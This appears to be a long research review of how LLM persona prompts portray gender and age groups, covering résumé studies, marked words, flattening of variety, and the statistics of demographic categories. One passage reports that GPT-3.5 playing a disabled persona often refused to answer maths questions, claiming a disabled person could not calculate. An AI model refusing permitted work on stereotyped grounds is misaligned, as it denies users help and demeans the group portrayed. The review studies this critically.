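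### Why the German résumés differ from the English ones

The German study found no broad difference in style, while Guilbeault and colleagues found that responses to the same kind of prompt portrayed women as younger and less experienced. Both studies used GPT-4o mini, so a newer model can't fully explain the difference. Gender effects also haven't disappeared from newer models in general, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gender gap in salary advice.

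However, the direction of a bias can change between generations of models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on résumé screening. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favored white applicants over Black ones by 2.1 percentage points, while each later model either favored Black applicants or showed no significant gap. This result concerns race and depends on a single older model, so it suggests only that a gender effect found in 2024 may not have the same direction in newer models.

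Language probably explains the *Fachkraft* pattern, which depends on a choice that English doesn't require. It less convincingly explains the lack of a difference in style. The Japanese experiment found gender effects outside English, but it tested how models rate résumés, not how they write them.

The difference in tasks most likely explains the different results. Guilbeault and colleagues gave the model only a name and an occupation, and had it invent the applicant's age and experience. Leininger and colleagues set every applicant's age at 40 and supplied a profile with about 95 answers on skills, education and preferences, so the model didn't have to invent an age and had to guess much less about what kind of worker the applicant was.

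The two studies also measured different things, and a résumé can give a woman fewer years of experience without being shorter or using warmer words. The German profiles contained no employers or dates, so the models had to make up a work history. Counting the years of experience in those résumés would show whether the gap from the English study appears there too. Repeating the German prompt without the age would show whether GPT-4o mini also portrays women as younger in German.

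## Persona-written text compared with what people say about themselves

Researchers have to compare persona-written text with answers from real members of the group the persona belongs to, because no statistics show how women, for example, would describe their lives or explain their politics. Government statistics can help to show whether a model makes the women in its résumés too young. Persona-written text can include a tone of voice, an invented hardship or a reason for an opinion, all of which a rating from 1 to 5 leaves out.

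### Marked words and lower test scores

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) developed the method of counting marked words that Lutz and colleagues later used. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 descriptions from prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The reference groups are men and white people, the defaults that English speakers usually leave unstated. For each word, the method divides the difference between its log-odds in the two groups' texts by the estimated uncertainty. A word is marked if the result, z, is above 1.96.

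Suppose a word appears 30 times in 10,000 words written as women and 10 times in 10,000 words written as men. The odds of the word appearing are about three times as high for women, and the z-score is about 3.0. If the counts were 3 and 1, the odds ratio would be about the same, but the z-score would be only about 0.95, so the difference could easily be chance. The full method also adjusts for how common the word is in the rest of the collection. For a combined group such as Asian women, a word must stand out against both the white personas and the male ones.

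Marked words can be compliments, such as "independent", which appeared only in the portrayals of women. Cheng and colleagues argue that reversing a stereotype in this way still reinforces it. They also found that the models used more words from published lists of stereotypes than people did when describing themselves, but that comparison covered only Black and white people.

A persona can also change how well a model answers questions that have a correct answer. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tested 19 personas on 24 sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. It often refused to answer on the grounds that a disabled person could not do the calculation.

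Gender mattered little in the June model, and the woman persona scored highest of all 19. No two gender personas differed significantly on more than 3 of the 24 sets. In the other models, the most sets on which any two gender personas differed significantly was 13 for Llama 2, 23 for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 1 for GPT-4 Turbo. Gupta and colleagues ran one persona instruction once on each of these three models, but ran three instructions three times each on the June model, so the testing may explain some of the difference. The single instruction required "strict accordance" with the identity, as did one prompt in the study of angry men and sad women. Gupta and colleagues did not test age.

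### Why a persona might sound like an outsider

A disabled persona that says it can't do mathematics sounds like an outsider's idea of a disabled person. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested whether personas generally reflect outsiders' views in this way, and proposed two mechanisms that would make personas unreliable.

First, most online text doesn't state its author's gender or age. When the words "non-binary person" do appear, the author may well be someone who isn't non-binary. A model therefore learns what goes with those words partly from outsiders. Wang and colleagues expect this to matter most for groups that outsiders discuss more than members do.

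The second mechanism is supposed to explain flattening. Training penalizes a model by −log q for each token, where q is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Cross-entropy is the average of these penalties. Wang and colleagues argue that minimizing it rewards the most likely answer and so erases differences within a group.

This explanation is incomplete, because cross-entropy also penalizes a model for giving too little probability to the less common answer. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real split. Suppose 60% of women's texts on a topic express one view and 40% express another. A model that gives the first view a probability of 0.6 has an average penalty of −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.67, using natural logarithms. If it gives that view 0.9, the penalty rises to 0.98.

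Instruction tuning is a more likely cause of flattening, given Sorensen and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models. Wang and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their experiment can't show which stage of training removed the variety.

### Insiders, imitators and models

The experiment covered 16 identities. For each one, 100 Americans who belonged to the group answered as themselves, and 100 who did not answered as they imagined a member would, for a total of 3,200 participants. Six of the identities were women, men, non-binary people, Generation Z (18 to 26), Millennials (27 to 42) and Baby Boomers (59 to 77). None of the generational groups covered ages 43 to 58. The other ten identities were based on race, race combined with gender, or disability.

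The same questions went to four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, the smallest chat version of Llama 2, and Wizard Vicuna, an open model trained on data without moralizing answers. Each model was told to "Speak from the perspective of a woman living in America", with the identity changed as needed, and gave 100 answers per identity and question. One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Two more asked for political opinions, one on immigration and the other on gun regulation for the gender groups or criminal justice for the generations.

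To find out whether a model's answers were closer to the members' answers or to the imitations, Wang and colleagues used six measures:

- Two compared wording, based on how many words and word pairs two answers shared. One took the average distance to all the human answers, and the other took the distance to the closest one.
- Two compared meaning in the same two ways. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
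- Two compared positions on a five-point scale, for example from conservative to liberal. One was the earth mover's distance between the two sets of positions, and the other was the difference between their means.

For example, if GPT-4's answer as a woman is 0.20 from the closest answer by a woman and 0.15 from the closest imitation by a man, it counts as closer to the imitations. The researchers tested whether such differences held on average over the 100 answers. They first removed words such as "woman" from all the texts, so that a phrase like "as a woman" would not decide the result.

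### Which personas resembled imitations

Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for the question about life in the group and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the model's answers were significantly closer to the imitations. It also includes two groups not defined by gender or age, for context.

| Persona | Life in the group | Political opinions |
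| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Woman | No majority | 26 of 48 |
| Member of Generation Z | No majority | 27 of 48 |
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |

If the models had been equally close to both sets of answers, chance would have produced about one such result in 48. The finding is most consistent for non-binary people, a group that outsiders often discuss. It is less clear for women and Generation Z, whose personas barely passed the halfway mark, and only on political opinions. The researchers do not single out men, Millennials or Baby Boomers.

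The counts look like more evidence than they are, because all six measures use the same answers. They also don't measure how large the differences were. With 100 distances on each side, a t-statistic of 2, roughly the threshold for significance, corresponds to a difference of only about 0.28 standard deviations.

Some of the human answers may also have come from a chatbot. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers and estimated that 8 of the people imitating women had used a language model and that none of the women had. The estimates for the non-binary group were 6 imitators and 2 members. The researchers found no reliable way to filter these answers out, so they kept them. This could distort the measures based on the closest answer, since a few chatbot-written imitations could be the closest match for many of a model's answers. The other measures are less affected, and 32 of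 48 is so many that chatbot use is unlikely to explain the whole result for non-binary people.

Imitators also have no personal experience to draw on, so their answers may be more generic than the members' own. Any generic text would then be closer to the imitations than to the members' answers, even if it contained none of an outsider's prejudices. The result shows that these personas were poor substitutes for members, but it doesn't fully establish why.

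### How much variety the personas lost

Wang and colleagues measured flattening by calculating how many unusual words and word pairs each answer contained, how far apart the answers were in meaning, how much their embeddings varied in total, and how many of the scale's five points the 100 answers covered. All four models gave less varied answers than the group's real members on every question, by nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five points.

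The count of three may be slightly too low. People placed their own answers on the scale, but GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. It was given one example each for points 1, 3 and 5, so it may have used 2 and 4 too rarely. This can't explain the loss of variety in wording and meaning, which didn't depend on the scale.

In answers about non-binary life, the models repeatedly described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. They missed details that real participants gave. One participant described being transmasculine and using both "he" and "they", and another wrote about disputes over who counts as non-binary. A researcher who read a hundred simulated answers would learn that pronouns are a problem, but not that non-binary people differ in which ones they use.

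### How women, men and non-binary people judged the portrayals

Interviews can show whether a portrayal bothers the people it describes, which distances between texts can't. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine non-binary or transgender people, eight women and eight men about stories that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote in February 2024. The stories were about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or "a person" in situations such as buying a car, going through college or applying for jobs. ChatGPT wrote about the characters rather than answering as them, so the interviews are indirect evidence about personas.

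There were 40 stories each about women, men and non-binary people. The non-binary characters' challenges included being misgendered, which came up 13 times, and their goals often included promoting inclusion. The men's challenges were mostly unemployment and rejection letters, and the women's most common challenge was a lack of money. The stories described all three groups with some form of the word "resilience", 27 times for women, 21 for non-binary people and 16 for men.

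The non-binary and transgender participants were the most critical of the non-binary characters. Several found the stories condescending, and one objected to "reducing the identity of a non-binary person to a struggle". Most of the men also noticed how heavily these stories emphasized identity, but two saw nothing wrong, and one reader thought one of the stories had a perfect plot. Women disliked the shy and hesitant female characters, while some men found the stories about women "quite perfect". One woman noticed that female characters gained independence over the course of their stories, while male characters seemed to have it from the start. This matches the older study, in which "independent" was a marked word.

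The interviews are limited evidence because 25 people with an average age of about 26 can't represent their genders, and the interviewer asked them directly whether ChatGPT was making assumptions about gender. But the interviews do suggest that a research team with no non-binary members might find a simulated non-binary answer plausible and miss what is wrong with it.

### Gender and personality in stories

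*Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (Kumar, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 nano, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. Six models were given personas of workers in India and wrote 23,400 short texts, such as lesson plans and letters. The prompts varied the worker's gender, occupation and personality, but not age.

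The score for each sentence compares its embedding s with two reference points, one averaged from sentences containing words such as "dominates" and the other from sentences containing words such as "empathetic":

bias(s) = cos(s, male) − cos(s, female)

The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge, so a positive score means the sentence is closer to the male stereotype. Each text gets the score of its most extreme sentence. A text whose sentences score 0.03, 0.04 and −0.08 therefore gets −0.08, even though two of its three sentences are closer to the male stereotype.

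Male personas moved the scores toward the male stereotype and female personas moved them toward the female one, with a larger effect for male personas. Several personality traits had a larger effect than gender. Psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people) moved the scores toward the male stereotype, but so did agreeableness and honesty. This contradicts the paper's statement that socially desirable traits weaken male-stereotyped language. Because such opposite traits moved the scores in the same direction, part of the effect may come from adding any personality description. A comparison with a placebo description could have tested this.

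The traits moved the scores of male and female personas in the same direction, away from the female stereotype. Kumar and colleagues interpret the shifts as stronger gender stereotyping, which is reasonable for the male personas. It doesn't fit the female personas, because describing a scheming woman in male-coded language doesn't make her more stereotypical by this measure.

Three annotators checked 100 pairs of texts, each with one text that had a personality description and one that didn't. They found the text with the description more stereotyped in 66% of English pairs and 72% of Hindi pairs. This supports the claim that personality descriptions add stereotypes, but it doesn't show how often the annotators agreed with the score on individual pairs. The study also has no texts by real Indian workers for comparison.

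### Are ratings safer than free text?

On the tasks closest to rating, Wang and colleagues found no sign that personas resembled outsiders. These tasks were more constrained, and the answers hardly differed between identities. This is encouraging for anyone who uses personas only to collect ratings, but the tests were narrow. In one task, people and models explained whether they found three messages toxic, and the personas differed only in race. The gender task was to rewrite complaints more positively, which is not a rating. Neither task compared personas from different generations.

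Group members and the people imitating them also gave their most similar answers on these tasks. If men can imitate women's answers almost perfectly, a model's answers can't be much closer to the men's imitations than to the women's own answers. A lack of misportrayal in this sense doesn't mean that the ratings were accurate. The loss of variety also appeared on these tasks.

*LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025), which compared survey ratings with generated text, also suggests that the format matters. The models' ratings of different groups resembled those of human participants, including their stereotypes. In free text, the models portrayed bisexual and non-binary people more negatively and focused on their hardships. A test that used only ratings would have missed much of this.

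But a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 found clear distortion in models' ratings. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared how 193 people and five open models rated 50 groups, each defined by a combination of traits. The models rated historically marginalized groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and rated privileged groups, such as white heterosexual men, more positively.

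The average earth mover's distance between the models' ratings and people's was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline of about 0.32, calculated from differences within the human ratings. Arif Khan and colleagues also checked whether the models matched people equally well for different groups. All five models fell below a four-fifths threshold for disability, race, nationality, language and socioeconomic status, a list that does not include gender or age.

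These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues because the tasks were different. Deciding whether a message is toxic focuses the model on the message, whereas a request to rate a group of people is almost a direct request for a stereotype. The risk of stereotyping in a rating task therefore depends on what the model rates as well as on the format.

Limiting a persona's answers to ratings can also hide a stereotype. A reader can notice one when a simulated blind person explains immigration policy in terms of not being able to see the border, as happened in Wang and colleagues' experiment. If the same persona gives a rating of 4 instead of 3, the reader can't tell from the number whether a stereotype was the reason. In Occhipinti and colleagues' study, the woman persona raised offensiveness ratings, which looked wrong only when compared with real women's ratings.

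### Speaking for a group

Wang and colleagues argue that a simulated answer can do harm by replacing a real one. Their main example is disability research. Parents and caregivers have often spoken for autistic people and favored medical treatment, while autistic people asked for accommodations and less stigma. Researchers have also studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people, who don't navigate the world as blind people do. In both cases, other people's accounts replaced the group's own, and the group lost influence over decisions about their lives.

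Part of this argument would hold even if the model were accurate. If a simulation predicted women's answers perfectly, a company that relied on it would still have decided not to ask any women, so women would have had no chance to object to the question or raise something new. The argument is weaker where the realistic alternative is no study, since nobody would have asked women then either.

A second objection is that identity prompts essentialize, or treat a trait such as gender as a fixed essence that explains what a person thinks. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* also lists this as a fallacy. GPT-4 wrote openings such as "Hey sis" when asked to comment on a friend's post as a Black woman, and "Hey buddy" when asked to comment as a white man.

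Demographic personas are easiest to replace when someone wants only a wide range of reactions, for example to a new app. Wang and colleagues compared them with personas based on star signs, personality types, political leanings or random details such as having a cat named George. Demographic traits weren't necessary for the widest range of answers in any of the four models. Personas with random details usually produced the widest range, although one measure favored them because the models repeated the details in their answers. Someone who needs to know how older people in particular would react can't replace age with a star sign, and the answers then have to match those of real older people.

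Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be justified when it supplements human participants (as in a pilot study), when a study would otherwise cost too much, or when the material could distress people. They consider simulated answers about what it is like to belong to a group the most serious case, and labeling a less serious one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which researchers use simulations to choose which human study to run next.

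Pilot studies are a sensible exception because real participants can correct the simulation's mistakes, but only on questions the researcher still asks them. If simulated women and men agree about a product, the researcher may drop the question about gender and miss a real difference. Testing a few of the dropped questions on people would show how often this happens.

### Names and higher temperature as partial remedies

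Wang and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the problems. The first was to replace the identity label with a name, such as Emily Miller or Darnell Pierre, because online text is more often linked to an author's name than to a stated identity. They used two names each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

Names often brought the answers for Black women and Black men closer to those of real members of these groups, but didn't close the gap completely, and there were exceptions such as Black men in Llama 2. Names helped less for white women and white men. The researchers report the gains as t-statistics, which don't show how large the improvement was in practical terms. The instruction also changed from "Speak from the perspective of" to "Speak exactly like", so the names may not account for all of the improvement. The experiment did not test names for different generations.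 A name can't identify someone as non-binary, so names can't help with the gender group that has the clearest problem. Lutz and colleagues found that names reduced stereotyping, but did not find that they improved the match with survey answers.

The second remedy was to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how readily the software picks less likely tokens. If a token has probability p(i) at the normal temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is

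p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. At a temperature of 1.4, these become about 0.61, 0.29 and 0.09. The rarest token is now almost twice as likely, whether it is an unusual opinion or a meaningless string of letters.

GPT-4's answers had as many unusual words as people's only at a temperature of 1.4, by which point they were partly nonsense. They were still less varied than people's answers on the other three measures. Wizard Vicuna stayed coherent at higher temperatures but broke down by 1.8, with the same result.

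Restricting the model's output to the five letters prevents nonsense answers to a rating prompt, but a higher temperature then only moves the ratings toward an even spread. Simulated women could then disagree with each other as often as real women do, but not necessarily about the same comments.

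## What two genders and a few age groups leave out

Researchers can't detect differences between people they put in the same category. Most experiments with persona prompts compare only women with men, and many use only two or three ages or age groups. These choices determine which personas the model plays and whose ratings it has to match.

### Sex, gender and the word in the prompt

The prompt in the EXIST experiment gave "Sex" as "female" or "male", while Magnossão de Paula and colleagues describe the results as gender differences. Many surveys also blur the two. *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), a National Academies report for the US National Institutes of Health, defines sex by bodily traits such as chromosomes, hormones and reproductive anatomy. Gender includes a person's own sense of who they are (gender identity), how they show it to others, and what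 society expects of them. "Non-binary" is an umbrella term for identities other than man or woman. The report concludes that researchers should not treat sex and gender as interchangeable, and that gender is more relevant in most research with people.

A descriptor in a prompt measures neither sex nor gender, because it affects the output only through associations the model learned from text. "Sex: female" may bring up more medical and legal associations than "You are a woman" does. Magnossão de Paula and colleagues used only the first wording, so their results can't show whether the choice of wording matters.

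The human ratings have a similar problem if the annotators answered a single question that didn't distinguish sex from gender. The National Academies recommend two questions, one about sex assigned at birth and one about current gender. A transgender woman can then answer "male" to the first and "female" to the second. Adding "transgender" as a third option to a single question works less well. In one American survey that asked both questions, about half of the people counted as transgender gave their gender as male or female, so a single question would probably have missed them.

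Even the recommended questions are a compromise. The gender question's answers include "female" and "male", which are terms for sex, and non-binary people have to write in their own term. The report calls for research on adding "non-binary" as an answer.

Names are an even less direct measure. Weeber and colleagues chose names from North Carolina's voter register and used a name for a group only if 90% of the voters with that name belonged to the group. When names were the cue, they renamed the non-binary persona "unisex". They also cite researchers who question whether inferring gender from a name is valid or ethical.

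### Why non-binary people drop out of the results

The offensiveness sample in the placebo study by Schäfer and colleagues contained 2,219 ratings by women, 2,157 by men and 124 by non-binary people. The standard error of an average measures how far it typically falls from the group's true average, and equals s/√n for n independent ratings with standard deviation s. If the ratings in each group were equally spread out, the standard error of the average for non-binary people would be √(2,219/124) ≈ 4.2 times that for women.

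The regression compared each group with men, which adds the uncertainty in the men's average to both comparisons and lowers the ratio of their standard errors to about three. For the distance between GPT-4o's ratings and people's, the standard error was 0.12 points for non-binary people and 0.04 for women. GPT-4o's ratings were an estimated 0.06 points closer to non-binary people's than to men's. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 0.30 points closer to 0.18 points further away. GPT-4o's ratings were 0.22 points further from Black annotators' than from white annotators'. They could have been almost that much further from non-binary people's than from men's without the study detecting it.

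More ratings from the same people would help only a little. The 124 ratings probably came from about seven annotators, and the typical gap between an annotator's ratings and the model's had a standard deviation of 0.23 across annotators. With seven people, these differences alone give a standard error of 0.23/√7 ≈ 0.09, however many comments each person rates.

### Merging, dropping or recruiting

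Occhipinti and colleagues dropped non-binary annotators because there were too few for a stable comparison. They also dropped the age brackets 70–79 and 80–89, which had one annotator each. Excluding these groups avoids publishing noise as a finding, but it leaves the study with no evidence about them.

Merging a small group with a large one keeps the small group's ratings in the data but hides any difference between the two groups. For example, if seven non-binary people give an average rating of 3.6 and 130 women give an average of 3.0, the merged average is 3.03, almost the same as the women's.

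Merging several small groups into "other" can hide differences between them. If one group rates comments 0.3 points higher than average and an equally large group rates them 0.3 points lower, "other" looks average. Schäfer and colleagues kept non-binary people separate but merged the rarest racial groups this way in their regression. They also excluded ratings by anyone who had declined to give demographic information, a group whose views may differ from those of other raters.

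Only recruiting more people adds information, but doing so through a general sample is expensive. In the 2020 General Social Survey, a large American survey, 0.39% of respondents said their gender was not among the listed options, according to the National Academies. At that rate, a study would need about 26,000 participants to include 100 such people. Targeted recruitment is far cheaper. Wang and colleagues used Prolific to collect answers from 100 non-binary people, as many as from women and from men.

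A targeted sample needs checking too, because a few mistaken answers can distort a small group. If 4 people in 1,000 are non-binary and 4 of the other 996 tick the non-binary box by mistake, half of the people recorded as non-binary are misclassified. The National Academies raise this concern about counts of transgender people. They also warn against assuming that everyone who writes in a different term is non-binary, since some people use the text box to protest against the question.

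Few people seem to mind being asked about their gender. In the 2020 survey, 0.3% of respondents skipped either of the two questions. People skip questions about income far more often, according to the National Academies.

### What an age group costs

Suppose people's ratings rise steadily with age, and a sample has equal numbers of people at every age from 20 to 80. Values spread evenly over a range of width L have a variance of L²/12, so the variance of age is 60²/12 = 300. Splitting the sample at 50 and treating everyone in each half as the same age removes the variance within each half, which is 30²/12 = 75. That leaves 225, so the two age groups keep 75% of the age-related variance in ratings.

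With k equal groups, the share of the explained variance that survives is

1 − 1/k²

Three age groups keep 89% of the variation in ratings that exact age explains, and six keep 97%. If exact age explains 4% of the variation, two equal groups explain only 3%, and a researcher needs about a third more people to detect the trend equally reliably. The loss is greater when most people are near the middle of the age range. With a bell-shaped distribution of ages, two equal groups keep only 2/π, or 64%. This loss is the standard statistical objection to turning a continuous measurement into categories.

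Unequal age groups keep less of the variance in age than the same number of equal groups. If ages were spread evenly from 18 to 75, the three EXIST groups (18–22, 23–45 and 46 or over) would keep about 80% of it, not much more than two equal halves would. EXIST recruited equal numbers of people for each group, so it probably lost less than this.

A wide age group also makes it unclear who the persona represents. If people's offensiveness ratings changed by 0.01 points per year of age, the rate at which their distance from GPT-4o's ratings grew in the placebo study, ratings at ages 23 and 45 would differ by 0.22 points. Ratings at the midpoints of the two younger EXIST groups, ages 20 and 34, would differ by only 0.14 points. A model prompted with "Age Group: 23-45" would then have to give one answer for people whose ratings differ more than those of the two groups' midpoints.

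### What ages 25 and 60 can't show

AlDahoul and colleagues gave their personas exact ages when they tested reactions to headlines, but only 25 and 60. Two ages aren't enough to show the shape of a trend. For example, the invented ratings below follow three different patterns, but all rise by 0.35 points between 25 and 60.

| Age | Steady rise | Peak in middle age | Late rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
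| 25 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 35 | 3.10 | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| 45 | 3.20 | 3.70 | 3.00 |
| 60 | 3.35 | 3.35 | 3.35 |

If ratings peaked exactly halfway between the two ages and fell equally on both sides, the study would find no age effect. A small shift in the peak could reverse the effect. Suppose one model's ratings peak at 38 and another's at 47, with curves of the same shape. The first model rates 25-year-olds higher than 60-year-olds, and the second does the opposite, although the models largely agree about age. Some of the contradictory age effects in the headline study could have arisen this way, but checking this would require personas of other ages.

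Human ratings don't rise or fall steadily with age either. In Pei and Jurgens' data, offensiveness ratings dipped among people in their late twenties. The EXIST age groups would hide such a dip, because they put people in their late twenties in the same category as people in their forties.

### Where a 45-year-old belongs

The experiments use such different age categories that the same person has different companions in each.

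| Experiment | Ages or age groups | Where a 45-year-old falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexism labels (EXIST) | 18–22, 23–45, 46 or over | With people of 23 |
| Twenty-three AI judges | Eight brackets from 18–24 to 60–69 | With people of 45 to 49 |
| Six cues to the user's identity | 18–34, 35–54, 55 or over | With people of 35 to 54 |
| Persona-written opinions | 18–26, 27–42, 59–77 | Nowhere |
| Reactions to headlines | 25 and 60 | Between the two |

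"Older" means something different in each study. The oldest group in EXIST starts at 46, an age that none of Wang and colleagues' three generations includes.

The survey for POPQUORN, the source of the offensiveness and politeness ratings, offered both 50–54 and 54–59 as age groups, so a 54-year-old could choose either. Schäfer and colleagues noticed this overlap but kept the original groups to preserve detail. Their tables also label the two oldest groups "60-64" and ">65", so a 65-year-old fits neither. Occhipinti and colleagues avoid the overlap by using a single 50–59 bracket, but their brackets for people in their forties span only five years.

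Weeber and colleagues handled this better by putting an exact age in each prompt and grouping the answers only for the analysis. Anyone with the raw answers could group them differently or fit a curve.

### Age or year of birth

A 60-year-old may answer differently from a 40-year-old because people change as they get older, or because the two grew up in different decades. Researchers call the second explanation a cohort effect. A cohort is a group of people born at about the same time. A single survey can't separate the two explanations, because everyone of the same age in it was born at about the same time.

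Suppose a survey in 2006 finds an average rating of 3.0 among 40-year-olds and 3.4 among 60-year-olds. The table shows what a second survey would find if ratings depended only on age, and what it would find if they depended only on year of birth and the trend between generations continued.

| Survey | 40-year-olds | 60-year-olds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 2026, if only age matters | 3.0 | 3.4 |
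| 2026, if only year of birth matters | 2.6 | 3.0 |

In the last row, people born in 1966 give the same rating, 3.0, at 40 and at 60, yet each survey shows an age gap of 0.4 points. Even two surveys can't fully establish whether the gap comes from age or year of birth, because the same figures would appear if ratings rose by 0.4 points between 40 and 60 while everyone's ratings fell by 0.4 points over the twenty years between surveys. Age equals the survey year minus the year of birth, so researchers need an outside assumption to separate steady effects of the three.

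A persona prompt such as "You are 60 years old" usually doesn't specify when the person was born, and a model's training text describes 60-year-olds from many decades. A generation label specifies a range of birth years instead. The Baby Boomers in Wang and colleagues' study were 59 to 77 in 2023 and are about three years older now. Someone who repeats the study in 2033 will have to choose between the label and the ages, since they will no longer describe the same people. Stating both the age and the current year would at least tell the model which 60-year-olds the researcher means.

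### How little a profile says about one person

Finer categories can describe a group better but may still predict an individual's ratings poorly. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how much of the variation in human ratings the raters' recorded traits explain across ten datasets, using a regression that gave each text its own average. On POPQUORN, all the traits together explained 2.9% of the variation in offensiveness ratings and 1.4% in politeness ratings. Differences between the texts explained about 29% and 44%, respectively.

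Explaining 2.9% of the variance reduces the typical prediction error by only about 1.5% (1 − √(1 − 0.029)). Gender and age are just two of the traits in that regression, so together they can explain at most 2.9% of the variance in it.

Across the ten datasets, the share explained by traits ranged from 0.5% to 10.6%. (The paper's text gives 1.4% as the minimum, but its table includes a lower figure.) The dataset with the highest share also recorded attitudes and behavior. Traits of that kind explained about 72% of the variation in votes in the 2012 American presidential election, which helps explain why Argyle and colleagues could simulate voters so well from detailed backstories.

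Hu and Collier's regression assumed straight-line effects and no interactions, so it would miss a peak in middle age or an age effect that occurs only among women. They call it a weak baseline for this reason. A more flexible regression might find larger effects, but it would need data from more people to distinguish them from chance.

They also gave six models, all now obsolete, the profiles of individual annotators. This reduced the average error by 0.05 points on politeness and 0.22 on a large toxicity dataset. But the share of variation in people's ratings that the models' ratings explained fell by 0.02 and 0.01. That share doesn't change if a model raises or lowers all its ratings equally, whereas the average error does. The profiles therefore seem to have corrected the general level of the ratings on these two datasets without helping the models distinguish between annotators. On another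 toxicity dataset, the explained share rose by an average of 0.06, mostly because of one Llama 2 model.

A prompt might fail because the model hasn't learned how traits relate to ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether a model could learn this through training. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on each of the five DEMO datasets, which contain 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. They gave the model the text alone or added the annotator's traits (age, gender, race and education), the annotator's ID number, or both. They repeated each training run 30 times with different random seeds.

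When the model predicted known annotators' ratings of new texts, the traits improved its accuracy somewhat and the identification number improved it much more. Giving it both worked about as well as giving it the number alone. When it predicted new annotators' ratings, adding the traits to the text improved its accuracy very little.

The researchers then compared annotators who had a unique combination of traits with those who had a common one, and found that the gain came mainly from the unique group. The model had probably used "a Hispanic woman of 40 to 44 with a college degree" to identify one annotator and memorized her ratings, without learning anything about Hispanic women in general. Tahaei and Bergler's gain from training on the EXIST annotators' demographics could have the same cause if the same people appeared in their training and test data.

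The evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues tested mainly one model, and they cite an earlier study by Fleisig and colleagues in which traits improved predictions while identification numbers made them worse. Still, the result from Orlikowski and colleagues suggests that someone who wants to predict a particular woman's ratings should show the model some of her earlier ratings. Their models with identification numbers also came closer to the real spread of ratings on texts people disagreed about, so learning from individuals may reduce flattening.

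### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring how individuals behave from group averages. Hu and Collier mention it, as do Orlikowski and colleagues. The invented example below has two panels of raters, one mostly men and the other mostly women.

| Panel | Share of women | Women's mean | Men's mean | Panel's mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
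| B | 80% | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

In both panels, women's offensiveness ratings are half a point lower than men's. Panel B has more women, but its average rating is higher for some other reason, perhaps because its members come from a stricter online community. Someone who saw only the panel averages might wrongly conclude that women find comments more offensive.

A related mistake is to treat a correct group average as a description of each member. People aged 60 to 64 rated the POPQUORN comments 0.31 points more offensive than the youngest group did. If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, a randomly chosen person from the older group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the youngest group only about 59% of the time. A model that always predicted a higher rating from the older person would be wrong in about two of every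 five pairs, even though it had the direction of the group difference right.

Neither mistake is a reason to avoid studying groups. Occhipinti and colleagues state that they use broad categories only to define the groups whose ratings they compare with the models', not to stand in for individuals. A company makes the mistake when it uses a group persona to predict what a particular customer thinks.

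### Reasons to keep coarse groups

Coarse groups have enough people to compare. Occhipinti and colleagues use two genders, eight age brackets, three racial groups and three levels of education, which make 144 combinations. The offensiveness task had only 251 annotators, an average of fewer than two per combination, and finer categories would leave even fewer people in each.

The same arithmetic makes coarse groups better for privacy. Replacing the eight brackets with exact ages from 18 to 69 would raise the number of combinations to 936, and probably more than half of the annotators would have a combination no one else shared. Anyone who knew such a person's traits could then find their ratings in the published data, including those of sexual or political material. The National Academies recommend collecting only the data a study needs and always letting people decline to answer. For non-binary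 and transgender people, disclosure can also lead to harassment or discrimination.

Shared categories also make studies easier to compare. The National Academies criticize the variety of gender questions in American surveys because it makes results hard to combine. Two studies that both use "women" and "men" are at least roughly comparable, which may not be true of two studies with different lists of ten genders.

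Sometimes the question being studied also determines the categories. American law against age discrimination at work protects people aged 40 and over, so an audit of hiring software may need to divide applicants at 40. Of the age groups in the table above, only one of the eight brackets starts there. The National Academies noted in 2022 that, until recently, most American identity documents offered only male and female as options. If a company's prompt says only "You are a woman", a test of that prompt has to use the same words, however crude the category is.

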